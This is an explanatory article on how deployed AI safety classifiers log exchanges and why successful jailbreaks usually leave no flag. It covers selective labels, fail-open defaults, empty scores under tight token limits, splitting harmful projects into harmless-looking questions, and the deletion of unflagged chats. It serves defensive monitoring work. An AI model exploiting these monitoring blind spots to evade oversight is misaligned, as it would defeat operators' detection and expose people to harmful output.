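# Detecting evasion that safety classifiers miss in deployed systems

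## How a safety classifier decides and what its log records

A safety classifier is a statistical model that scores content for harmfulness so that a larger system can act on the score. Companies that offer AI chatbots use these classifiers to screen what users ask and what the language model answers, and to stop answers that would, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Email providers and social networks use similar filters against spam and abusive posts. Some users try to get harmful content past these filters, which is called evasion, or more often jailbreaking when the filter guards a language model.

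No known classifier stops every evasion attempt, so the operator (the company or agency that runs the service) needs some way to find the attempts that succeed. The system logs the attempts that the classifier detects, but it usually logs a successful attempt as an ordinary permitted request. How much the operator can learn from these records depends on what the classifier computes and how much of that the system keeps.

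### From the request to the log entry

The unit to count is the exchange, which is one user request and the system's response. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a certain chemical. Before the language model writes anything, the classifier reads the request and produces a score that rises with the estimated probability of harm. If the score is above a threshold that the operator set in advance, the system records a flag and normally blocks the exchange, so the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the request goes to the language model.

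The answer is scored as well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic in which a classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. A 600-token answer therefore receives up to 600 scores, and the highest determines whether the system stops it.

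The system then writes a log entry, and operators can choose what it records. The cloud provider AWS sells a ready-made filter, and AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* shows what the filter returns to the program that called it. In one example, the operator has forbidden a certain kind of financial advice, and the reply contains the action taken, the refusal text for the user and the name of the forbidden topic. By default, the reply covers only content that the filter detected. Developers can request full output to get entries for content that the filter checked and let pass, but AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* reference page notes that this option does not cover word filters. The reply is not itself a stored log, but an operator who stores only the default reply will have details about detections and very little about everything else. A plain log of this type might hold a time,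 an account and a flagged or unflagged mark for each exchange.

### Input, output and whole-exchange classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. This design can miss a request and an answer that each look harmless alone but are harmful together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer with the request in view. They then paid outside testers to attack both designs. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. A weakness counted as serious if the attack got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The exchange classifier's rate was about half that of the pair, but two weaknesses are too few to estimate the improvement precisely.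 It also cost about 50% more to run.

The cascade saves computation by having a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final design of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. In OpenAI's cascade, according to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, a fast classifier first decides whether content concerns biology, and a slower reasoning model then places it in a taxonomy of biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers with cybersecurity added.

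An exchange passed to the second stage is flagged only if the stronger classifier finds something wrong. Otherwise, the user receives the answer as usual. A harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the stronger classifier, so improving that classifier would not help catch it.

Developers set thresholds partly according to what a false alarm does at each stage. OpenAI chose a threshold for its topic classifier that caught at least 95% of the biology-related content in a test set, since a false alarm at that stage only uses some computation. A false alarm at the last stage denies a legitimate user an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the second-stage threshold of one of their cascades so that the classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Choosing a threshold by its flag rate limits the number of flags,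 but not the number of harmful exchanges that score below the threshold.

### The four outcomes

Counting a classifier's mistakes requires a definition of "harmful". Sharma and colleagues listed permitted and restricted categories in ordinary language, under which explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. The quality of the response also matters, because evasion can make it worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to a science test, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Their graders therefore counted a response as harmful only if it met at least half as many criteria on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's response. From here on, a "harmful exchange" is one whose response gives prohibited help, or would have if the exchange had not been blocked.

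Once that threshold is set, every exchange falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flags it. Suppose a service handles 10,000,000 exchanges a day and flags 5,000 of them, or 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured this flag rate for their cascade, but the other figures here are made up. Of the day's exchanges, 500 are harmful, and the classifier flags 400 of those and misses 100.

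| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives, or missed exchanges) | 500 |
| Harmless | 4,600 (false positives) | 9,994,900 (true negatives) | 9,999,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flagged (400 out of 500, or 80%). The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct (400 out of 5,000, or 8%). The base rate is the share of all exchanges that were harmful (500 out of 10,000,000, or one in 20,000).

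The classifier wrongly flags only 4,600 of 9,999,500 harmless exchanges (0.046%), but its precision is just 8% because harmful exchanges are so rare. Precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the rate of false alarms on harmless exchanges and b is the base rate of harmful exchanges. This formula gives 8% for the invented day, but 99.9% for the same classifier on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful.

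For this reason, precision figures from test sets do not apply to live traffic, and recall figures apply only if the harmful exchanges in the test resemble those that users produce. OpenAI reports a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 for its reasoning monitor. The test set was deliberately hard. It included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that biologists labelled by hand. Recall on everyday traffic might be higher than 0.838 because much of that traffic is easier, or lower because the test would not include new evasion methods.

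Overall accuracy is even less helpful, because a classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.995% of exchanges correctly, compared with 99.95% for the hypothetical classifier.

The flag rate is also easy to mistake for the false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. In the invented service the two rates would be close, at 0.05% and 0.046%. But confusing them means counting every flag as a false alarm, when 400 of the flags on the invented day are correct detections.

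### What the operator can and cannot read

The operator can use the log to count all exchanges and all flags, then subtract to get the number of unflagged exchanges. If reviewers read the 5,000 flagged exchanges, they can sort the 400 correct flags from the 4,600 false ones and calculate the precision. They will sometimes have to guess, because when the system blocks a request before the model answers, nobody knows whether the model would have refused anyway.

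The log alone does not show how many malicious inputs the classifier missed. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines a filter's risk as the probability that it passes an input, given that the input is malicious. To estimate this risk, one divides the number of malicious inputs the filter passed by the total number of malicious inputs. Both counts require the true label of each input. A test set includes these labels, but a log has the classifier's verdict for every exchange and a true label only where a person or a stronger system has reviewed the exchange. Reviewers who look only at flagged exchanges never label the ones the classifier missed.

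Two very different days can therefore produce the same log. The table compares the invented day with another on which the classifier flags the same 5,000 exchanges but misses 1,600 harmful ones.

| Quantity | Invented day | A worse day | Where the operator finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Log |
| Flags | 5,000 | 5,000 | Log |
| Unflagged exchanges | 9,995,000 | 9,995,000 | Log |
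| Correct flags | 400 | 400 | Review of the flags |
| Precision | 8% | 8% | Review of the flags |
| Missed exchanges | 100 | 1,600 | Neither |
| Harmful exchanges | 500 | 2,000 | Neither |
| Base rate | 0.005% | 0.02% | Neither |
| Recall | 80% | 20% | Neither |

An operator who carefully reviewed every flag still could not tell whether recall was 80% or 20%. The first day's 100 missed exchanges are among 9,995,000 unflagged ones, about one in 100,000, and the log marks them all the same way.

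Spam filters also compare a score with a threshold, but their operators get some of the missing labels from users, who can report junk mail in their inbox with a click. A user who receives a harmful answer that the classifier missed has little reason to report it, because they asked for it. The operator of a language model therefore has to get the labels by other means, such as an offline monitor, a classifier or reviewer that examines stored exchanges after the user has received the response. When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it listed jailbreak detection as a task separate from the real-time classifiers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists estimating how often users breach the real-time classifiers as one purpose of offline monitoring.

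### Evasion, error and the model's own refusals

A classifier can miss an exchange through ordinary error, as when a user asks a harmful question in plain words and gets an answer because the classifier's training examples hardly covered the subject. A miss is an evasion only if the user shaped the request, or the form of the answer, to keep the score low. The 100 false negatives include both kinds, and the log has no column for intent that would separate them.

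The difference matters because people reuse evasion methods that work and pass them on, whereas an ordinary error tends to stay within the topics the classifier handles badly. The most serious type of evasion is the universal jailbreak, which Anthropic describes as a systematic prompting strategy that reliably gets past both the model and the classifiers around it. If such a method spreads and adds 300 missed exchanges at the invented service the next day, recall drops from 80% to 50% while the number of flags stays at 5,000.

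Harmful text can also reach a user through a malfunction. In tests that Sharma and colleagues ran, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the content. The classifier had detected the harm but the block had failed, so in a case like this the log does contain a flag.

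Finally, the classifier is usually a second barrier, because developers also train the language model itself to decline harmful requests. Test results for the two barriers are easy to confuse. OpenAI, for instance, ran some jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without its production classifiers, using a fixed set of prompts and attackers that adapted over several turns. A successful attack in these tests shows that the model failed to refuse, but not whether a classifier would have caught the answer. In other jailbreak tests, OpenAI attacked the model together with its safeguards, so a success means that both barriers failed. Sharma and colleagues found that a model alone refused 14% of synthetic jailbreak attempts, and that the model with classifiers refused more than 95%. With a later model and different prompts, written by experienced testers with doctorates in relevant fields, OpenAI found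 that training alone produced a safe response in about 88% of cases, leaving about 12% for the classifiers to catch.

An unflagged log entry may therefore be a request that got past the classifier but that the model then refused. No harmful content reached the user, and the exchange does not count among the 100 misses. The user may still be testing an evasion and planning to return with a better one, but a plain log marks the exchange the same way as a harmless request, such as one for a recipe.

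## Why a successful evasion usually leaves no event

Operators learn about problems through events, such as an alert, an entry in a reviewer's queue or a jump in a daily count. In a simple screening system, all of these depend on a flag. A successful evasion keeps the classifier's score below the threshold, so the classifier records no flag and none of these events occurs.

Most faults in a computer system are easier to notice than a successful evasion. When a database crashes, the programs that depend on it fail and report errors. But when a classifier gives a harmful exchange a low score, every program runs normally and the user gets an answer at the usual speed. Adding alerts does not help if they all depend on that same score.

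A gradual decline in accuracy also leaves no event. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody supplies true labels, which may take days or weeks in a live safety system.

### What the system keeps of a permitted exchange

A cluster of scores just below the threshold, such as 0.88 when the threshold is 0.90, could show the operator where to look for evasion. But some commercial filters do not report these scores. According to Microsoft's documentation, when every generated answer passes its content filter, the response to the calling program contains no moderation details. AWS's default reply also omits them.

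According to another Microsoft page, the filter uses four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and labels safe content too. The label shows that the filter ran, but if an evasion causes the filter to rate a harmful answer "safe", that answer gets the same label as harmless content.

The text of the exchange may also disappear sooner if it wasn't flagged. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, says the company keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days, so a user who gets a prohibited answer without a flag can normally get the company's copy removed by deleting the conversation. On its commercial products, Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them as violations.

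Some business customers have arranged for Anthropic to store none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this option for Mythos-class models on June 9, 2026, and requires 30 days of storage instead. The older arrangement continues for other models. After the 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These limits protect customers' privacy, but whether any text is left to investigate often depends on whether it was flagged.

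Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its examples include users who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, and espionage or extortion campaigns that involve many separate tasks. A classifier that judges each exchange alone cannot detect such a pattern, even if it judges every exchange correctly. If someone divides a harmful project into twenty ordinary programming questions, each answer may be harmless by itself, and a classifier with perfect recall would still record nothing.

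### Who complains

Users report false alarms to the operator. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, a developer complains that the filter blocks inoffensive phrases, more often in French than in English, and makes the chatbot unusable in ordinary conversation. The developer had already rephrased questions, adjusted the settings and studied the log of blocked requests.

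Users rarely complain about a miss, because they wanted the answer. Other people may be harmed by what the user does next, but a fraud victim, for example, seldom knows that a chatbot helped write the message. An operator who tunes the classifier based on complaints will therefore mostly hear reasons to raise the threshold. Raising it may increase misses, but the operator will see only the drop in complaints.

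### Labels for flagged cases only

Human reviewers could supply the missing labels, but flags usually determine what they read. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the conversations that the company stores under its 30-day rule. Approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, and Anthropic's example is content that an automated system has flagged.

Statisticians call this difficulty the selective labels problem, which arises when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the true outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether the defendant returns for trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what would have happened. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges chose them, partly for reasons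 missing from the written record. With a safety classifier, the unlabeled cases are instead the ones let through, because reviewers label only the exchanges that the system stopped.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences between judges. The most lenient judge releases the most defendants and so produces the most known outcomes. An algorithm chooses which of those released defendants to detain, until it releases as few as a stricter judge does, and the researchers then compare the failure rates. An operator would instead need a stricter classifier, run on part of the traffic, to produce labels for exchanges that the usual threshold lets through. A system with one classifier and one threshold for everybody has no such variation to use.

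Filling in the missing labels by assumption is also risky. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding training data in cases where human experts consistently make the same decision, if there is reason to believe the consistency comes from expertise. But a classifier that consistently passes a certain type of request may have a blind spot. If the operator labelled those requests harmless and retrained on them, the new classifier would learn to allow the evasion.

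In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. Doctors screen men for prostate cancer by measuring the level of a protein called PSA in the blood, but they generally recommend a biopsy only if the level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. They therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an invented example with 500 patients who have a scan.

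| Scan result | Biopsy finds disease | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%. But 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales the cases found in each group up to the group's full size. The 50 cases found among patients with abnormal scans become about 67, and the 5 found among patients with normal scans become 50. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

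The correction depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. An operator whose reviewers read only flagged exchanges can't make the correction, because it requires some verified results from the unflagged group. On the invented day in the previous section, all 400 harmful exchanges that reviewers found had been flagged, so a naive calculation gives a recall of 400 out of 400, or 100%. It gives the same result on the day when the classifier missed 1,600.

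This problem does not affect the precision of the flags. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, a test's predictive values remain unbiased if only the test result determines who gets verified. An operator who reviews every flag, or a random sample of flags, can therefore trust the precision they measure.

Researchers have often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites Greenes and Begg's review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias the investigators had not recognised. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

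### Why counting flags does not help

The two invented days produced the same log because the number of correct flags equals recall multiplied by the number of harmful exchanges. The operator knows the product but neither factor.

Trends in flag counts have the same weakness. Suppose a new evasion method spreads through the invented service and cuts recall from 80% to 40%, while users still send 500 harmful requests a day. Correct flags fall from 400 to 200. Because the 4,600 false alarms continue, total flags fall only from 5,000 to 4,800, a 4% drop that an operator could easily attribute to a quiet day. Reviewers who read every flag would notice that the correct ones had halved, but they could not tell whether users had sent half as many harmful requests or the classifier had caught half as large a share of them. A manager might even report the decline as evidence that the safeguards discourage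 attackers.

### A classifier that breaks without an error

A classifier can also stop working properly when nobody is trying to evade it. Some classifiers take embeddings as input instead of text. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. If developers update the language model, the same text may produce different numbers, and a classifier trained on the old ones may misclassify the text.

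Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested this with a simulation. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and trained a linear classifier on embeddings from two Qwen language models. They then left the classifier unchanged and altered the embeddings of the test comments with random noise, a shift in one fixed direction or a rotation.

The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, began at about 85% to 90%. It fell by less than five points when the size of the alteration was below 0.01, but above 0.02 it was close to 50%, which is no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence in its verdicts fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched only average confidence might have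 thought that the classifier was still working.

The alterations were larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They equate a size of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, which is correct for a shift in one fixed direction, but the random noise changes each of the embedding's 896 numbers separately. Together these changes have a length of about 0.6 (0.02 times the square root of 896). The embedding itself has a length of 1, so the noise turns it by roughly 30 degrees.

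The result for the fixed direction is puzzling for another reason. Such a shift adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, so the order of the scores and the ROC-AUC should hardly change. The paper reports that the ROC-AUC collapses under this shift too, but does not explain why. It acknowledges that real model updates may alter embeddings differently and that the size of those changes is unknown. The exact figures therefore need replication before anyone applies them to a deployed system.

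The failure would also look different in live traffic. Half of the test comments were toxic, but only one in 20,000 exchanges on the invented service is harmful. A classifier that guessed at random might flag millions of harmless exchanges a day, and the operator would notice within minutes. A change that lowered all scores by the same amount would be much harder to notice. The classifier would still rank exchanges correctly, but fewer would reach the threshold, so both flags and false alarms would decline, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier and testing it on fresh labelled examples after every model update, because average confidence cannot reveal the problem.

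### Failures recorded as passes

Sometimes the classifier produces no score, and the surrounding software has to handle the missing score. Leong found a case of this by accident when he asked 31 language models to rate the risk of various prompts from 0 to 1, with a limit of 16 tokens per answer. Twelve of them appeared to rate everything as extremely dangerous, even harmless questions. Several of the 12 were reasoning models, which write hidden notes before they answer, and the notes count towards the limit. These models used up their tokens before they wrote a number, and Leong's program recorded the empty answers as 1.0, the highest risk. Before he found this, Leong had suspected that the high ratings were a side effect of the models' training.

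He then deliberately tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He had each rate 50 harmless and 50 adversarial prompts. With a 16-token limit, none returned a valid score. With a 500-token limit, o3 and o4-mini each returned 100 valid scores and Gemini returned 99, and all three models separated the two groups perfectly.

Leong's program treated an empty answer as unsafe, so the failure caused false alarms, which he noticed. A program with the opposite default would have let all 50 adversarial prompts through and recorded them as safe. Leong has no data on how many operators use that default or such a tight token limit, but limiting tokens is a common way to save money, and an empty answer comes with no error code.

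A moderately tight token limit could be worse than a very tight one. Leong found that o3 needed about 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the harmless prompts, but about 117 for half of the adversarial ones. At 80 tokens, his fitted curve implies valid scores for almost every harmless prompt, but the measured rate for adversarial prompts was 13%. An operator who tested that limit only on everyday questions would conclude that the monitor worked. The comparison covers one model and a small set of prompts, and the adversarial prompts were also longer, so it does not show that harmfulness caused the difference. Even with a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten adversarial prompts in a follow-up test.

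Defaults also matter when a screening service times out or has an outage. The system can either reject the request (fail closed) or let it proceed unscreened (fail open). Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* offers both settings for Model Armor, Google's screening service, and fails closed by default. But according to *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, Google's documentation allows its Vertex platform to skip screening and continue when Model Armor is unavailable or has certain internal errors. An unblocked answer therefore does not prove that screening took place.

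Operators have a reason to fail open, since otherwise a fault in the filter shuts down the whole service. The harm depends on which requests go unscreened. If the invented service failed to screen a random 0.1% of its traffic, 10,000 exchanges a day would pass without a score. At a base rate of one in 20,000, about one harmful exchange would be among them every two days. The number could be far higher if harmful requests caused failures more often than harmless ones, as adversarial prompts did with o3, or if users learned when the filter was down. If the log records only whether an exchange was flagged, an unscreened exchange looks the same as one that passed. Microsoft advises developers to check the filter's result for an error as well as for a block, which is the minimum needed to tell unscreened exchanges from those that passed.

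### When an evasion does leave traces

Earlier failed attempts may reveal an evasion. People who develop a new method usually fail several times first, and the classifier may flag some of those failures. If it has an independent 80% chance of catching each harmful request, the probability that it misses five in a row is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%. A series of flags followed by an unflagged exchange on the same subject is therefore suspicious.

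Earlier failed attempts are limited as evidence of evasion. If the model itself refused them and the classifier did not flag them, nothing unusual appears in a plain log. The user may also have practised from another account or on another company's system. Someone who copies a method that already works may succeed at the first attempt and leave no failures, and widely shared methods produce the most misses.

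Evidence can also come from outside. A user may publish a prohibited answer, a researcher may report the method, or the police may find a saved conversation on a suspect's computer. Such a report gives the operator a true label that did not depend on the classifier, but it may arrive months after the exchange. By then the operator may have deleted its own copy of the conversation because nothing had flagged it.

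## Making the classifier record signals as well as block

An operator can narrow these gaps by having the system record the same fields for every exchange, whatever the classifier decides. The classifier computes a score even for the exchanges it lets through, which a plain log doesn't include. Keeping the score doesn't raise recall by itself, but it lets the operator sort the hypothetical day's 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges by how suspicious they looked.

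### The record for each exchange

A useful record can be short. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Account and conversation codes | K7Q2, 0193 | Connecting exchanges by the same user |
| Highest score and its position | 0.88 at token 412 | Finding exchanges just below the threshold |
| Threshold in force | 0.90 | Interpreting the score later |
| Status of the score | Valid | Separating a low score from a missing one |
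| Versions | Classifier 14, language model 6 | Tracing a change in scores to an update |
| Action | Recorded, not blocked | Counting what the system did |
| The model's own response | Answered | Separating answers from refusals |

The account and conversation codes are pseudonyms that the system can compute from the real identifiers with a secret key. One account then always gets the same code, but a reviewer without the key can't recover the identifier from it. This protects users only partly, since the text of a conversation may reveal who wrote it. The codes also don't link multiple accounts opened by the same person.

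Each record should include the threshold as well as the score, because operators change thresholds. If an operator raises the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90, an exchange that scores 0.88 will no longer trigger a block. Recording both numbers lets the operator count how many such exchanges the change let through. Version numbers similarly help the operator trace the effects of updates. They should include the language model's version, because an update to that model can make a classifier that reads its activations less reliable.

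The status field needs more than two values. Besides valid scores, it should cover empty answers, timeouts and unscreened exchanges, all of which a badly written program can record as passes. It should also cover impossible scores. When Leong asked language models to rate harmless prompts from 0 to 1, his program stored one rating of 5.0 and another of 1945.0. Both came from errors in parsing the models' replies, and his analysis capped them at 1.0 and counted them as false alarms. A language model used as a classifier may also refuse to rate a prompt. Leong recommends treating refusals as a sign of high risk and logging them separately.

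If each record takes 300 bytes, the hypothetical service would write 3 gigabytes a day, which costs little to store. The text of the exchanges takes more space and raises harder privacy questions, so an operator may keep it for less time than the records.

### Four actions instead of two

A system that only allows or blocks exchanges, with a blocking threshold of 0.90, treats a score of 0.88 the same as a score of 0.01. A system with four actions can allow the exchange, record a flag without blocking, escalate the exchange to a stronger classifier or a person, or block it. An operator might record a flag from 0.50, escalate from 0.70 and block from 0.90.

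Website operators have long worked this way. A web application firewall checks requests to a website for signs of an attack. ModSecurity is a widely used one, and the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for it. A sample configuration in LevelBlue's *Advanced Topic of the Week Traditional vs. Anomaly Scoring Detection Modes* offers two modes. In traditional mode, the firewall denies a request as soon as one rule matches. In anomaly scoring mode, each matching rule adds points, and the firewall waits until the end of the request phase to decide whether to deny the request. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, the rules keep separate totals for the request and the response and compare each with its own threshold.

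Varnish Software's *OWASP CRS* lists the default points as 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice, with a default threshold of 5 for requests. One critical match is therefore enough to block a request. Two notices add up to 4, so the request goes through, but the operator can still log the score the firewall computed. The threshold and the action are separate settings. In Cloudflare's *Evaluation example*, a request collects 26 points. With a threshold of 25, the firewall shows the visitor a challenge instead of blocking the request, and with a threshold of 40 it would do nothing.

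A firewall's points come from named rules, so an analyst can see which suspicious patterns a request contained. But a neural classifier produces a single number, and an analyst can't tell from a score of 0.88 what raised it. The text of the exchange is therefore more important for a safety classifier than for a firewall.

### Running a classifier without letting it act

Firewalls can also run in a detection-only mode, which Avi Networks' *iWAF in Anomaly Scoring Mode* contrasts with enforcement. *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 4 Scoring* (2026) advises operators who install the new rules to spend at least a week in this mode before they turn on blocking. The week gives them a baseline for how often the new rules match ordinary traffic.

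In a shadow deployment, a new classifier scores live traffic and the system stores its verdicts, while the old classifier continues to make the decisions. The operator learns how many users the new classifier would have refused before it refuses anyone. The stored verdicts also help with the selective labels problem. The old classifier may have missed the exchanges that only the new one flags, and reviewers can read the complete answers because they weren't blocked.

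A shadow deployment can't show how people would respond to the new classifier, because nobody has a reason to evade a classifier that doesn't act. When the live classifier cuts an answer short, the shadow classifier also receives only the part before the cut.

Operators should also check that the shadow classifier has no effect. *Access blocked using anomaly scoring with a high threshold* (Fourie, 2019) describes a hosting company that set its firewall threshold to 1,000 points so that it would detect without blocking. Customers still reported occasional blocks.

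### The wider blocking margin of Claude Fable 5

An operator who is unsure about borderline exchanges can block them too. Anthropic did this with the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited use, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do in authorised tests; low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign use, such as debugging. It intends to block the first two for now and allow benign use.

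Classifiers have trouble finding the boundary between these categories, so Anthropic added what it calls a safety margin. The classifier blocks a request unless it looks very clearly safe, so it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, accepting more false alarms to be more confident that the classifiers catch harmful requests.

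In a hypothetical example, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 flags 20,000 more exchanges a day, 50 of them harmful. Recall rises from 80% to 90%, and precision falls from 8% to 1.8%. If the operator recorded these 20,000 exchanges without blocking them, the model would answer the harmless requests but also the 50 harmful ones.

Blocking more requests also means that reviewers more often can't see what the model would have answered. The record should at least include the classifier's score, so an operator can separate blocks within the margin from blocks of clearly harmful requests. How much an operator should block depends on the harm a single answer could do. Letting an answer out to learn from it may be reasonable for spam but would be indefensible for help with a biological weapon.

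### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces two scores for a suspicious exchange with little computation. Its first stage, a linear probe, uses the language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

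Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe scores every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that sentence even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm, so that a low score on a harmless opening was barely penalised. They also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm. In operation, the system uses a running average that favours recent tokens. This smoothed score is the one to store because the system compares it with the threshold.

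The second-stage classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose it scores a suspicious exchange at −4 and the probe scores it at +2. The system blocks exchanges with a combined score above 0. With the weights of 0.45 for the classifier and 0.55 for the probe, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the user gets the answer. If the log kept only the −0.7, it would not show that the two components disagreed strongly.

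Combining the probe with the separate classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On test exchanges from earlier attacks, their rankings were less similar than those of two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure the result, so the measured benefit is somewhat optimistic. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the pairs with a probe.

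The paper compares four systems on cost and on the share of production queries they refused.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final cascade uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the two-stage cascade. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, whereas its first generation of these classifiers added 23.7%.

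In the earlier two-stage version, the first stage used most of the remaining compute. It was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it escalated roughly 10% of traffic. If a full check takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 0.33 units per exchange and the second takes 0.1 on average, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total, which matches the paper's figure. The final version replaced this first stage with the probe, which takes almost no compute, and escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

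The 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, although a caption in the paper's appendix dates the refusal rates to the first week after deployment. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues published for the first generation. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older pair, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The clearest gain is therefore the saving in computation, which matters for monitoring because an operator can use it to run other classifiers that only record.

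### What escalated exchanges reveal

With an escalation share of 5.5%, the invented service would send 550,000 exchanges a day to the second stage and block 5,000 of them. The other 545,000 would go through even though the probe had flagged them as suspicious. In a plain log, they would look the same as the 9,450,000 exchanges that the probe didn't flag.

Suppose that 60 of the day's 100 missed exchanges are among the 545,000 escalated to the second stage, and the other 40 were never escalated. Then about one in 9,000 escalated exchanges is a miss, compared with one in 236,000 of the rest. The escalated group is still far too large to read in full, but the operator can sort it by the combined score or by the gap between the two scores and start at the top.

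The escalation share also helps the operator check whether the probe still works properly. If a model update lowered all the probe's scores, the share might fall from 5.5% to 4%, a drop of 150,000 exchanges a day that would be unlikely to happen by chance. A change in what users ask could have the same effect, so the operator would still have to look for the cause.

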